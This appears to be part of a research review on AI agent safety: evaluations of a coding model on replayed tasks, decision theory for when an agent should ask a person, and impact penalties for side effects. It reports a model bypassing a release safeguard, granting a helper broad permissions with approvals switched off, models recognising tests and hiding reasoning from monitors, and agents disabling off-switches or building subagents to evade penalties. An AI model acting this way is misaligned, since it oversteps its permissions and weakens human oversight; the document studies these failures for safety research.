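Counting these remarks can understate how often a model suspects a test, because it may not write its suspicion down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what appears there.

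### Replaying ordinary work

The best way so far to deal with models recognising tests is to build the tests from real work. For Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given Codex, removed the last step of each conversation, and had Astra produce a new one. Another model simulated the tools' replies, and a monitor graded the result for severity. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval.

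Sol received 73 flags at level 3 or above, about one in 740 tasks, and Astra received 34, about one in 1,600. These rates are far below those in AuthorizationBench because ordinary tasks rarely contain a trap and the threshold for level 3 is much higher than AuthorizationBench's. They are the closest available approximation of a rate for everyday work, but they reflect use by OpenAI's own engineers, and replaying a single step can't capture a mistake that builds up over many steps.

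The replays weren't perfectly convincing either. A model asked to pick the genuine record from a pair mistook Astra's replay for the real one 42.6% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol in 2.8%. Excluding every task where either model did so made little difference, and Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags.

OpenAI judged these cases from the chain of thought, where Astra reveals less, so some of the apparent improvement could be due to the monitor missing misbehaviour. This matters less for deletions, because OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions are usually obvious from the commands alone.

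*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects to drawing broad conclusions about a model's alignment from tests of everyday tasks. This is a reasonable response to OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model. It matters less to an organisation that wants to know whether a coding agent will delete its files, since the agent would do that during everyday tasks.

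Several of Astra's remaining flags raise concerns about unattended pipelines. In one, Astra rewrote a release script to add an exception to a safeguard that allowed live releases only from the main version of the code. In another, a user asked for an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the results once certain conditions were met. Astra gave the helper every available permission on the connected chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it to run.

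## Decision theory: when to act, wait or ask

The hourly helper that GPT-6 Astra set up runs with approval for individual actions turned off, which avoids many interruptions for its user but adds some risk. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a way to judge whether that risk is worth taking. Economists developed an important part of the theory in the 1970s for decisions about land.

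### The value of waiting for news

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a paper by the economist Claude Henry from the same year both dealt with irreversible choices. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the argument in its simplest form. An owner can develop a piece of wild land now or later, but can't restore it afterwards. Next year the owner will know more about what the land is worth in its natural state, but that knowledge is useless if the owner has already built on it.

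The architecture practice has the same kind of choice with a batch of old files. Suppose that deleting them now saves 10, in any unit of money, but there is a 5% chance that they are worth 100. The partner who made them will be back from holiday in a week and can say whether they are. By then the practice will have paid for more storage, so deleting them will save only 8.

| Choice | Files are worthless (95%) | Files are worth 100 (5%) | Expected value |
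|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 10 | −90 | 5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, delete anyway | 8 | −92 | 3 |
| Wait, learn the answer, then choose | 8 | 0 | 7.6 |

Without the news, deleting now is better than waiting. The news adds 4.6 to the value of waiting, which makes waiting the better choice. All of that gain comes from the one case in twenty where the practice learns that the files are valuable and keeps them.

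Economists call this 4.6 the quasi-option value. Fisher credits Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) with the usual interpretation, that it measures the value of information provided nobody has yet taken the irreversible step. It can never be negative, because anyone who receives information can ignore it. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion, so a practice that cared only about its average result would still wait.

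The practice's net gain from waiting is 2.6 rather than 4.6, because it gives up the 5 it could have had straight away. Fisher argues that the quasi-option value is equivalent to the option value that Dixit and Pindyck use for business investments. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the two. The quasi-option value is the value of learning if you wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's is the net value of waiting. In this example, both would be 4.5 if delay caused no loss. When delay does cause a loss, the decision should be based on the net value.

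Deleting files now is sometimes better than waiting, even though deletion is permanent. If the chance that the files are valuable were below about 2.2%, the practice would do better to delete them now. The OECD names three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. The last is easy to overlook. If there were only an even chance that the partner would remember the files, waiting would be worth 5.3, barely more than deleting now. A job that holds files for a week while nobody looks at them only delays the deletion, and the risk stays the same because nobody has learned anything about the files.

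### When to ask a person

Asking someone can get the model the information it needs sooner than waiting. Suppose the office manager always knows whether a file matters and answers at once. If the model deletes a file without asking, there is a chance *p* that the deletion is a mistake, and a mistake causes a loss of *L*, so the average loss is *p* × *L*. Asking avoids that loss but takes some of the manager's time, which is worth *c*. The model should ask whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *c*.

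If losing a signed lease would cost 200,000 and a question costs 5, the model should ask whenever its chance of error is above 0.0025%, or one in 40,000. If the file is a preview image that would cost 1 to produce again, the model should not ask even when it is sure to be wrong, because the question costs more than the image. The file's value can therefore matter far more than the model's confidence in deciding whether to ask. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, mention a related family of methods, "learning to defer", in which a program compares its own success rate with a human expert's.

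Real managers miss some share *m* of the model's errors, so a question is worth only *p* × (1 − *m*) × *L*. For the lease, a manager who misses half of them raises the threshold for asking from 0.0025% to 0.005%. The model should still nearly always ask, but half of its errors will get through. If the manager approves everything, asking is worthless. A trivial question may also cost more than 5 if it makes the manager less careful with the next one.

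A more serious problem is that the model may misjudge its own error rate. Suppose it estimates its chance of error at 0.001% when the true figure is 0.1%. It won't ask, and each such decision loses the practice 200 on average, when a question would have cost 5. It is also hard to show by testing that the error rate is low enough to skip the question, since 95% confidence in a rate below one in 40,000 would take about 120,000 independent trials without an error. And whatever leads a model to mistake a lease for rubbish is likely to make it confident in that mistake too. So when the possible loss is very large, it makes more sense to require a question for the whole category, such as anything in the contracts folder, than to rely on the model to judge when it is unsure.

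The rule should also count any harm from delay as part of the cost of asking. If a question asked at 2 a.m. has to wait until 9 a.m. and the wait would cost 500, perhaps because a full drive would interrupt an overnight job, the threshold for the lease rises a hundredfold, from 0.0025% to about 0.25%. A fairly reliable model might then be right to act without asking.

### How small risks add up

A risk that looks negligible for one action may matter across a pipeline of many actions. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 actions is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, each action's risk would have to be about 0.001%.

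Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that this multiplication doesn't strictly require independence, as long as each figure is the chance of disaster given that none has happened yet. But people usually know only an average over many actions, and then it matters a lot whether the errors are related.

Copies of one model are likely to make related errors. Suppose 1,000 firms each run the same model once, with an average 0.1% risk of disaster. If their errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one firm has a disaster, but more than a handful of disasters is very unlikely. If the errors are perfectly correlated, because every copy misreads the same kind of link, the chance of any disaster is only 0.1%, but all 1,000 firms would then lose their files on the same night. The expected number of disasters is one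 in both cases, but recovery is much harder when the errors are correlated, since a hosting company that can rescue one customer in half an hour may not be able to rescue a thousand.

Correlated errors also make it less useful to have a second copy of a model check the first. Two checkers that each miss 1% of errors would together miss 0.01% if their misses were independent, but still about 1% if they had the same blind spot.

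Adding up expected losses works as long as the practice can absorb the losses that actually occur. If one disaster would put it out of business, the loss *L* has to include everything the practice would have earned afterwards.

### Why trial and error fails

Software often learns by trial and error. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example where this fails. An agent can choose A or B. In one world, A earns a reward every time, while B leads to a trap where the agent never earns anything again. In another, A and B are swapped. The agent can't tell which world it is in without trying one of them, so no learning method does well in both.

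Most theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or that someone resets the world after each attempt. Some definitions of success also overlook irreversible mistakes. By one common standard, an agent succeeds if it eventually acts as well as possible from its current state. An agent that has erased a whole drive could meet that standard, because no agent could do better from that state.

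An agent must keep exploring to guarantee eventual success of this kind in every world that a computer could simulate. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that any given event will then either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The proof assumes that no course of action earns nearly the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

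A language model is in a better position than these agents because it has already learned a lot from text, including that leases matter, so it doesn't need to delete one to find out. But it can't determine from its training whether "lease_old_scan.pdf" is the only copy on a particular drive, so it should check before deleting the file.

### What researchers have proved about asking for help

Several researchers have tried to solve this problem by giving the agent a mentor, a person or trusted program that can choose an action on request. They measure the agent's regret, or how much worse it does than the mentor or the best possible agent. Ideally, both the average regret and how often the agent asks for help shrink towards zero. Kosoy proved an early result of this kind for a mentor that never enters a trap and has at least some chance of choosing the best action. The result covers only a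 finite number of situations and possible worlds.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops that restriction. Its agent keeps a long list of theories about how the world works, each with a probability. It takes the most probable theories until their probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, say 95%, and picks the plan with the best worst-case result across them. It hands over to the mentor if every plan could lead to zero reward, and sometimes when the mentor seems likely to do much better. Over time, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it hands over falls to zero.

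Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, one of the agent's theories matches the real world exactly, except that in that theory the event ends all reward forever. Experience can't refute this theory until the event occurs, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps considering it. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − *β*) / (*c* × *w*). Here *β* is the share of belief that the agent considers, *w* is the probability it first gave to the true theory, and *c* is how probable the theory in which reward ends was relative to the true one.

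This bound can require a lot of pessimism. If *w* were 1% and *c* were one in a thousand, keeping the risk below 1% would need a *β* of 99.99999%. The proof also assumes that the true theory is on the list and that a computer could recognise the event within set limits of time and memory. Cohen and Hutter say the agent is impractical to compute except in very simple cases. The guarantee also covers only the event's first occurrence. In the clean-up job, it would stop protecting the other leases once the manager had approved the deletion of one.

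Plaut, Zhu and Russell's approach doesn't need a list of theories about the whole world. In their model, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to keep the product of these chances close to the mentor's. They first show that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small groups, where an answer about one group reveals nothing about the rest. The agent never asks about most of the groups, so it has to guess, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up.

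The positive result needs two main assumptions. The mentor's behaviour must follow a pattern simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions, and advice must carry over between similar situations, with the risk of applying it growing at most in proportion to the difference between them. The agent follows what it has learned, but asks the mentor when a situation is too different from any in which the mentor chose the action it would take. As the run gets longer, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe over the whole run, compared with the mentor's, shrinks towards zero, and so does the rate at which it asks questions.

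Over *T* decisions in situations that take *n* features to describe, the extra risk falls roughly as *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)), and the number of questions grows roughly as *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)). With one feature and a million decisions, the extra risk is 1% and the system asks 100,000 questions. With ten features, the extra risk is 52% and it asks about 720,000. The guarantee weakens quickly as situations get more complicated, and files on a shared drive differ in far more than ten ways. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they are not forecasts for a real system.

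The assumption about similarity is also hard to check. Two scans can have nearly identical names and contents, yet only one may have a second copy. Plaut and colleagues accept any description of the situation that makes advice carry over, so the description could include the number of copies. But somebody has to know that the number matters and make sure the agent can see it.

That paper deals only with avoiding catastrophe, which an agent could do without being useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward, in a world with traps and no resets. The average regret and the rate of questions both go to zero, but so slowly when situations have many features that Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear". They also say that the method isn't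 ready for practical use, partly because it requires the agent to recognise unfamiliar situations perfectly.

In the newest of these results, by Ebtekar and Cohen, the agent earns rewards between 0 and 1 but is cautious because it believes that a reward of −*L* is possible, where *L* is very large. Once it has become used to good rewards, it treats anything new as not worth the risk, and it gives control to a mentor whenever its expected reward falls to −1 or lower. It also lets mentors take over at random, less and less often, so that it can learn from them. It does about as well as its best mentor for all but a shrinking fraction of the time.

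If *L* is large enough, the agent will never be the first to cause a given event. The required *L* doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event, so 100 more bits require an *L* about 10^30 times larger. No computer can run the agent exactly as defined, although approximations may be possible.

All these guarantees depend on the mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their mentors need only know a safe action, not recognise every dangerous one, which is less demanding than asking a manager to spot one bad line among 3,000. But if the mentor would delete the lease, the theorems allow the agent to delete it too. The theorems also assume that the agent asks before it acts, whereas agents in AuthorizationBench often overstepped first and asked later.

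### When doing nothing is the mistake

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor to ask and can only act or abstain. They show that acting without regard to how unfamiliar a situation is can lead to an infinite expected loss. Their method tries things out only in fairly familiar situations, where a mistake would be bad but not catastrophic, and stops once the evidence shows that acting does harm. They also prove that no method can guarantee good results if every situation is very unfamiliar, because the agent can't tell whether abstaining avoids a disaster or wastes every opportunity.

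In their model, abstaining always scores zero. That is reasonable for leaving an old file where it is, but doing nothing is often harmful too. A patient with sepsis may die while a program waits for approval to recommend treatment. A security agent that finds ransomware can shut down the server, which is disruptive, or wait for a person while the ransomware encrypts the remaining files. Shutting down the server keeps more options open in this case. Quasi-option value favours whichever choice does that, so it may well favour acting. Penalties for side effects face the same problem, since they need some standard for what should have happened if the agent had done nothing.

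A decision-maker who looks only at the worst case will have trouble in any of these situations, because almost any action or failure to act could conceivably lead to disaster. In Cohen and Hutter's design, an agent that took every conceivable theory seriously would find one in which each plan ends in ruin, so it would hand every decision to the mentor. They cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which similar extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent has a related weakness, because it can't tell good surprises from bad ones and so avoids some harmless improvements.

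Too much caution is also expensive when the stakes are modest. If nobody will find out more about the batch of old files, keeping them is worth 0 and deleting them is worth 5. A practice that refuses to delete anything with a bad worst case gives up about 5,000 over 1,000 such batches. It could easily absorb the occasional loss of 100, so refusing gains it very little, though the same refusal makes good sense for the lease.

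Often the best choice is a smaller action that leaves time to ask. If the drive fills up at 2 a.m. and the manager can't answer until nine, the job could delete just enough preview images to keep running overnight and leave the lease alone until the manager can decide.

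## Impact measures: penalising an agent for changing too much

The rule for when to ask a person depends on how much a mistake would cost. The architecture practice can estimate the cost of losing the lease, but it can't do this for every file on the drive. People who set an agent's goal also tend to describe the task and leave out most of what shouldn't change. An agent rewarded only for freeing disk space isn't penalised for deleting the lease.

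A side effect is a change that the task didn't call for. An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an action changes the world. The designer subtracts this score from the agent's reward, hoping that a general penalty for change will protect things nobody thought to list. Researchers developed the main measures between 2017 and 2021 for agents that learn by reinforcement in small simulated worlds. They have done much less with language models.

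### The parts of a penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the general form as

total reward = *r* − *β* × *d*(current state, baseline state)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how far the current state deviates from the baseline (the state used for comparison), and *β* is the weight of the penalty. A flat ban on irreversible actions would stop an agent from making an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. Under a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but saving a few seconds doesn't justify breaking a vase in the agent's path.

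Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) made an earlier proposal in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, for a very powerful AI with a careless goal such as "make paperclips". The AI maximises *U* = *u* − *μR*, where *u* scores the goal, *R* is the impact and *μ* is its weight. The baseline is a world where the AI never turned on because its start signal failed to get through a wire.

To measure *R*, they would describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If *V* is one complete set of answers, then

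*R* = the largest value, over every possible *V*, of |P(*V* if the AI is on) − P(*V* if the AI is off)|

So *R* is the biggest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any such description. The facts don't have to matter to anyone, as long as there are so many that an AI couldn't take over the world without changing some of them.

Using probabilities also means that a large effect counts as low impact if the AI couldn't have predicted it. For example, the AI might serve a voter apricots instead of biscuits and happen to swing a close election.

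### What to compare the result with

Later researchers mostly chose among three baselines.

| Baseline | What it compares the result with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How things were when the agent began | The agent may block changes that other people make |
| Inaction throughout | How things would be if the agent had never acted | The agent may undo the good its task did |
| Inaction at this step | How things would be if it had skipped only its latest action | The agent may leave slow damage to run its course |

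Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the first weakness with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten it, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent penalised for that loss can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes the problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway.

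In another of their examples, an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so the vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to stop the penalty, which researchers call offsetting.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, avoid it by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, so the rescue incurs a penalty only once. But this baseline can miss delayed damage. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole a moment later, and from then on the baseline includes its fall. The usual remedy is to simulate the future after the action and after doing nothing, and compare the results.

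### Relative reachability in a room with a vase

Krakovna and colleagues' own measure, relative reachability, asks how many states the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach:

*d* = (1/|*S*|) × the sum, over every state *s*, of max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(now; *s*), 0)

|*S*| is the number of possible states. In the simplest version, *R*(*x*; *s*) is 1 if the agent can get from *x* to *s* eventually and 0 if it can't. The "max" ignores any states that have become easier to reach.

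Suppose a room has two positions, left and right, and a vase that is either whole or broken. The agent starts on the left and has to get to the right. It can take a shortcut that breaks the vase or walk the long way round.

| State | Reachable if the agent does nothing | Reachable after it breaks the vase | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, vase whole | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, vase whole | 1 | 0 | 1 |
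| Left, vase broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, vase broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Breaking the vase removes two of the four states, so *d* is 2/4, or 0.5. The agent will break it only if the shortcut gains more than half of *β*. If the shortcut is worth 3 and *β* is 10, the penalty is 5 and the agent walks round. If *β* is 4, the penalty is 2 and the agent breaks the vase. Walking round carries no penalty, because the agent can always walk back.

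This assumes the penalty applies only once, which is true when the baseline is inaction at this step. With either of the other baselines, it would apply again at every later step. A "discounted" version also gives less credit for states that take longer to reach, so it slightly penalises even changes the agent could reverse.

### Attainable utility preservation in the same room

Turner and colleagues measure changes in what the agent could achieve instead of counting states. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which the agent doesn't have to pursue. For each one, *Q*(act) is the most reward it could go on to earn for that goal after taking the action, and *Q*(wait) is the most it could earn after doing nothing for a step. Then

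penalty = the sum, over the auxiliary goals, of |*Q*(act) − *Q*(wait)|

total reward = *r* − *λ* × penalty / scale

The scale is the sum of the *Q*(wait) values, which stops the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary goals. *λ* is the weight. The auxiliary goals can be random. In the room with the vase, two random goals might score the four states like this:

| | Left, whole | Right, whole | Left, broken | Right, broken | Best if it waits | Best after breaking |
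|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Goal B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Ignoring the time it takes to move, breaking the vase changes what the agent can achieve on goal A by 0.3 and on goal B by nothing. Dividing 0.3 by the scale of 1.7 (0.9 + 0.8) gives a penalty of about 0.18 × *λ*. Goal B alone would have given no protection, because its best state has a broken vase. About half of all random goals would also give no protection, but the chance that this is true of all five in a set of five is only about one in 32.

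The vertical bars in the formula mean that gains count as well as losses. If the vase were already broken and the agent had a single chance to mend it, mending it would also change goal A by 0.3. The scale would be 1.4, so the penalty for the repair would be about 0.21 × *λ*, slightly more than the penalty for the breakage. Relative reachability would not penalise the repair at all.

Turner and colleagues accept this oddity because a measure that ignored gains in ability would give an agent no reason to leave its off-switch alone. Disabling the switch counts as a gain, since the agent keeps abilities it would have lost by waiting.

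### Rewarding the agent for keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the thought that side effects matter because somebody may want something else done later. They pay the agent a bonus for tasks it could still do:

bonus = *β* × *D* × the sum, over possible future tasks *i*, of *F*(*i*) × *γ*^max(*n*, *n*′)

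*F*(*i*) is the probability of being given task *i* next. The agent would need *n* steps to complete that task from the current state and *n*′ steps from the baseline. *γ* is a number slightly below 1, so tasks that take longer earn less. *D* is 1 once the current task is over and 1 − *γ* before that. Because the reward uses the larger of *n* and *n*′, the agent earns nothing extra for making a future task easier than it would have been by default, so it gains nothing by snatching the sushi.

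In the room with the vase, if each of the four states is equally likely to be the next goal, breaking the vase cuts the bonus roughly in half. Relative reachability gives the same loss, and Krakovna and colleagues show that the two methods create the same incentives in any world without chance events. They also prove that, in such worlds, the bonus never gives the agent a reason to interfere with what would have happened anyway. Quasi-option value is based on a similar idea.

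*Be Considerate* (2021) points out that the bonus depends on the agent's own ability to complete future tasks. A lease matters because the practice's staff may need it, but the measure protects it only if the list of future tasks includes something like "find the lease".

### Results in small grid worlds

Krakovna and colleagues first tested their measures in 2018 on grids of a few squares. The table shows the results for discounted relative reachability.

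| Test | What the agent should avoid | Starting state | Inaction throughout | Inaction at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Taking the customer's dish | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Vase on a belt | Putting the rescued vase back | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Box | Pushing a box into a corner for good | Passed | Passed | Passed |

A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, failed the box test with every baseline. Pushing the box in either direction made an exact return impossible and incurred the full penalty, so the agent chose the quicker, more damaging route.

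An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the vase test, so these two tests mainly check whether a penalty introduces a new problem. Only the box test shows a penalty preventing damage. The researchers chose each weight by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on a measure of safe behaviour that the agent never saw. A developer who doesn't already know what the side effects are can't choose a weight this way.

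Turner and colleagues compared their method with relative reachability on five similar grids.

| Behaviour to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling the off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Putting a rescued vase back | Passed | Failed | Passed |
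| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The comparison isn't quite fair to relative reachability, which had to use inaction throughout as its baseline and ignore gains. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests with their own choices on both. The agent that passed all five had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test.

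The most encouraging result is that random auxiliary goals worked. The researchers used 30 by default, but five were enough on the crate test, which fits the one-in-32 calculation for the vase. Damage that rules out many goals will usually affect at least one of a few chosen at random.

The 2020 experiments on future tasks added puzzles in which the agent had to collect coins without jamming boxes against walls. A reward for being able to return to the start kept the agent from breaking the vase, but it didn't help with the boxes, because collecting a coin already made a return impossible. The exact future-task method with a baseline avoided side effects in every test it could complete, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. On that puzzle, an agent using an approximation of the method still caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for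 an agent without a penalty.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) argues that impact measures need more research before they can work in large, changing worlds, so it introduces a harder test. The test uses Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells, and a small disturbance can spread a long way.

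Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, rewarded agents for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The reward did not depend on the green cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agents disturbed those cells.

These worlds have billions of states, too many to give each one a random score. The researchers therefore had an agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a small neural network to compress what it saw into a single number. Raising that number became the only auxiliary goal, and it had no particular connection with green cells. The agent then trained for another million steps to learn how well it could do on this goal, before the researchers added the penalty.

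| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Removing red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Building among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Building while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

On two of the tasks, the penalty reduced side effects by more than 60% and the agent also earned more reward. Turner and colleagues suspect the penalty helped the agent learn. But the size of the benefit varied with the randomly generated worlds. In a separate set of runs on the easy building task, just over half of the side effects remained under the same settings.

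Agents trained with a cruder penalty, which compared each cell with its starting value, disturbed fewer green cells on the second and third tasks than agents trained with the attainable utility penalty, but they also earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, agents with the cruder penalty usually earned nothing. In the main comparison, the researchers tested each agent in the same worlds it had trained in, so those figures don't show how cautious the agents would be in unfamiliar ones.

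### Undoing good work and blocking other people

Comparing each action with inaction at that step stops an agent from putting the rescued vase back, but it also removes the agent's reason to clean up after itself. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't cancel the penalty.

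They recommend going back to comparing the agent's effects with what would have happened had it been inactive throughout, so that it has a reason to close the door. They also recommend rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, so that it doesn't undo its own work. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, reply that many tasks have no single moment of completion. A continuing reward also gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off, and may be large enough to make it ignore new side effects. They propose working out which changes follow from completing the task and protecting only those from being undone. This would require a model of cause and effect, and they leave open how to do it for tasks without a clear end.

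The problem of blocking other people's changes has a better solution, since either inaction baseline avoids it in the sushi test. But the proof covers only worlds without chance events, so it doesn't apply to the shared drive, where nobody can predict exactly what the staff would have saved or deleted if the agent had done nothing.

### Acting through a helper

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* argues that an agent can get round attainable utility preservation by building a second agent. The penalty depends on what the first agent could achieve, so the second agent could pursue the task without any penalty and, where necessary, hold the first back to keep its measured abilities the same.

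One reply is to apply the penalty to the agent's ability to do its main task, not to unrelated goals. A helper would then either raise the penalty by making the agent better at the task or be of no use to it. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure is also less exposed to this problem, because a powerful helper would disturb the measure's billions of facts no matter who built it. Both replies are theoretical, but helpers already exist, such as the hourly one that GPT-6 Astra set up.

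A large impact can also build up from many small ones. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that several low-impact AIs could together cause a large change that none of them would cause alone.

### Choosing the weight and the auxiliary goals

If the weight is too low, the penalty doesn't prevent damage, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the run, after which the agent could not achieve any auxiliary goal. The penalty then equalled the weight, *λ*, leaving a total of 1 − *λ*, so an agent with *λ* above 1 never finished. In SafeLife, raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

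A developer can start with a high penalty weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Turner and colleagues found that this seemed to work in their grid worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that it is safe in general, because the useful range might be so narrow that one small reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. For some tasks there may be no safe setting. When the damage is permanent, a developer can't find the right weight by lowering it slightly too far and then correcting it, except in a simulation that includes the same dangers.

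The choice of auxiliary goals is also poorly understood. Adding random goals helped in the grid worlds, but in SafeLife one goal worked well while four or eight did worse, which surprised the researchers. They found that more complicated goals were harder to learn, so the penalty may have relied on poor estimates.

### Harmless changes, good changes and dangerous inaction

Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller incurs a penalty for each kilogram of waste. The controller might choose a process that produces a little poison over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, because the penalty doesn't distinguish poison from oxygen. The penalty would also discourage the controller from removing carbon dioxide from the air as a beneficial side effect.

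A designer can fix this by giving more weight to the changes that matter, but then someone has to specify those changes, which impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary. A partial list might still be useful. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent on several related jobs and using those jobs as its auxiliary goals. An agent that had learned to handle vases would then avoid breaking them while it cleans.

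In a chaotic world, almost any action eventually changes the weather. Lindner and colleagues warn that an impact measure would heavily penalise every action of an agent able to predict such effects. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two exact futures, much as Armstrong and Levinstein did, but in 2021 they knew of no working version of this approach.

All these measures also need inaction to be a sensible point of comparison. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

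### Penalties for language-model agents

The closest recent application to language models comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They keep the form of attainable utility preservation but replace the *Q* values with scores from other models, called overseers. The main model proposes several actions and rates how useful each is. Each overseer scores the same actions and a cautious default, and the program picks the action with the highest value of

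usefulness − *λ* × the sum, over the overseers, of |score for the action − score for the default|

This removes the need to list states or learn values for auxiliary goals. The program also adjusts the weight *λ* after each action by adding *η* × (loss − *α*), where *α* is the rate of violations the operator will accept and *η* sets the size of the adjustments. With *α* at 5% and *η* at 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.095 and a clean step lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen clean steps therefore cancel one violation, so the violation rate settles near one in 20.

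Overman and Bayati tested this on text adventure games in which some choices involve lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, with five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as overseers. These are the results for one game, over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest choice | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
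| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The loosest setting cut violations by about 40% with no clear loss of reward. A test with a coding agent showed similar control over the rate of violations. The games had no "do nothing" option, so the default was whichever choice another call to Sonnet rated as having the fewest violations. Few real pipelines have such an easy way to identify the safe choice.

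The method is poorly suited to irreversible actions because it becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong. Even a target of 0.1% would allow about three bad deletions in a list of 3,000 files, and one of them could be the lease. If the practice counted a lack of complaints as success, the weight would keep falling until somebody looked for the lease two years later. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method suits long-run rates better than very rare catastrophes.

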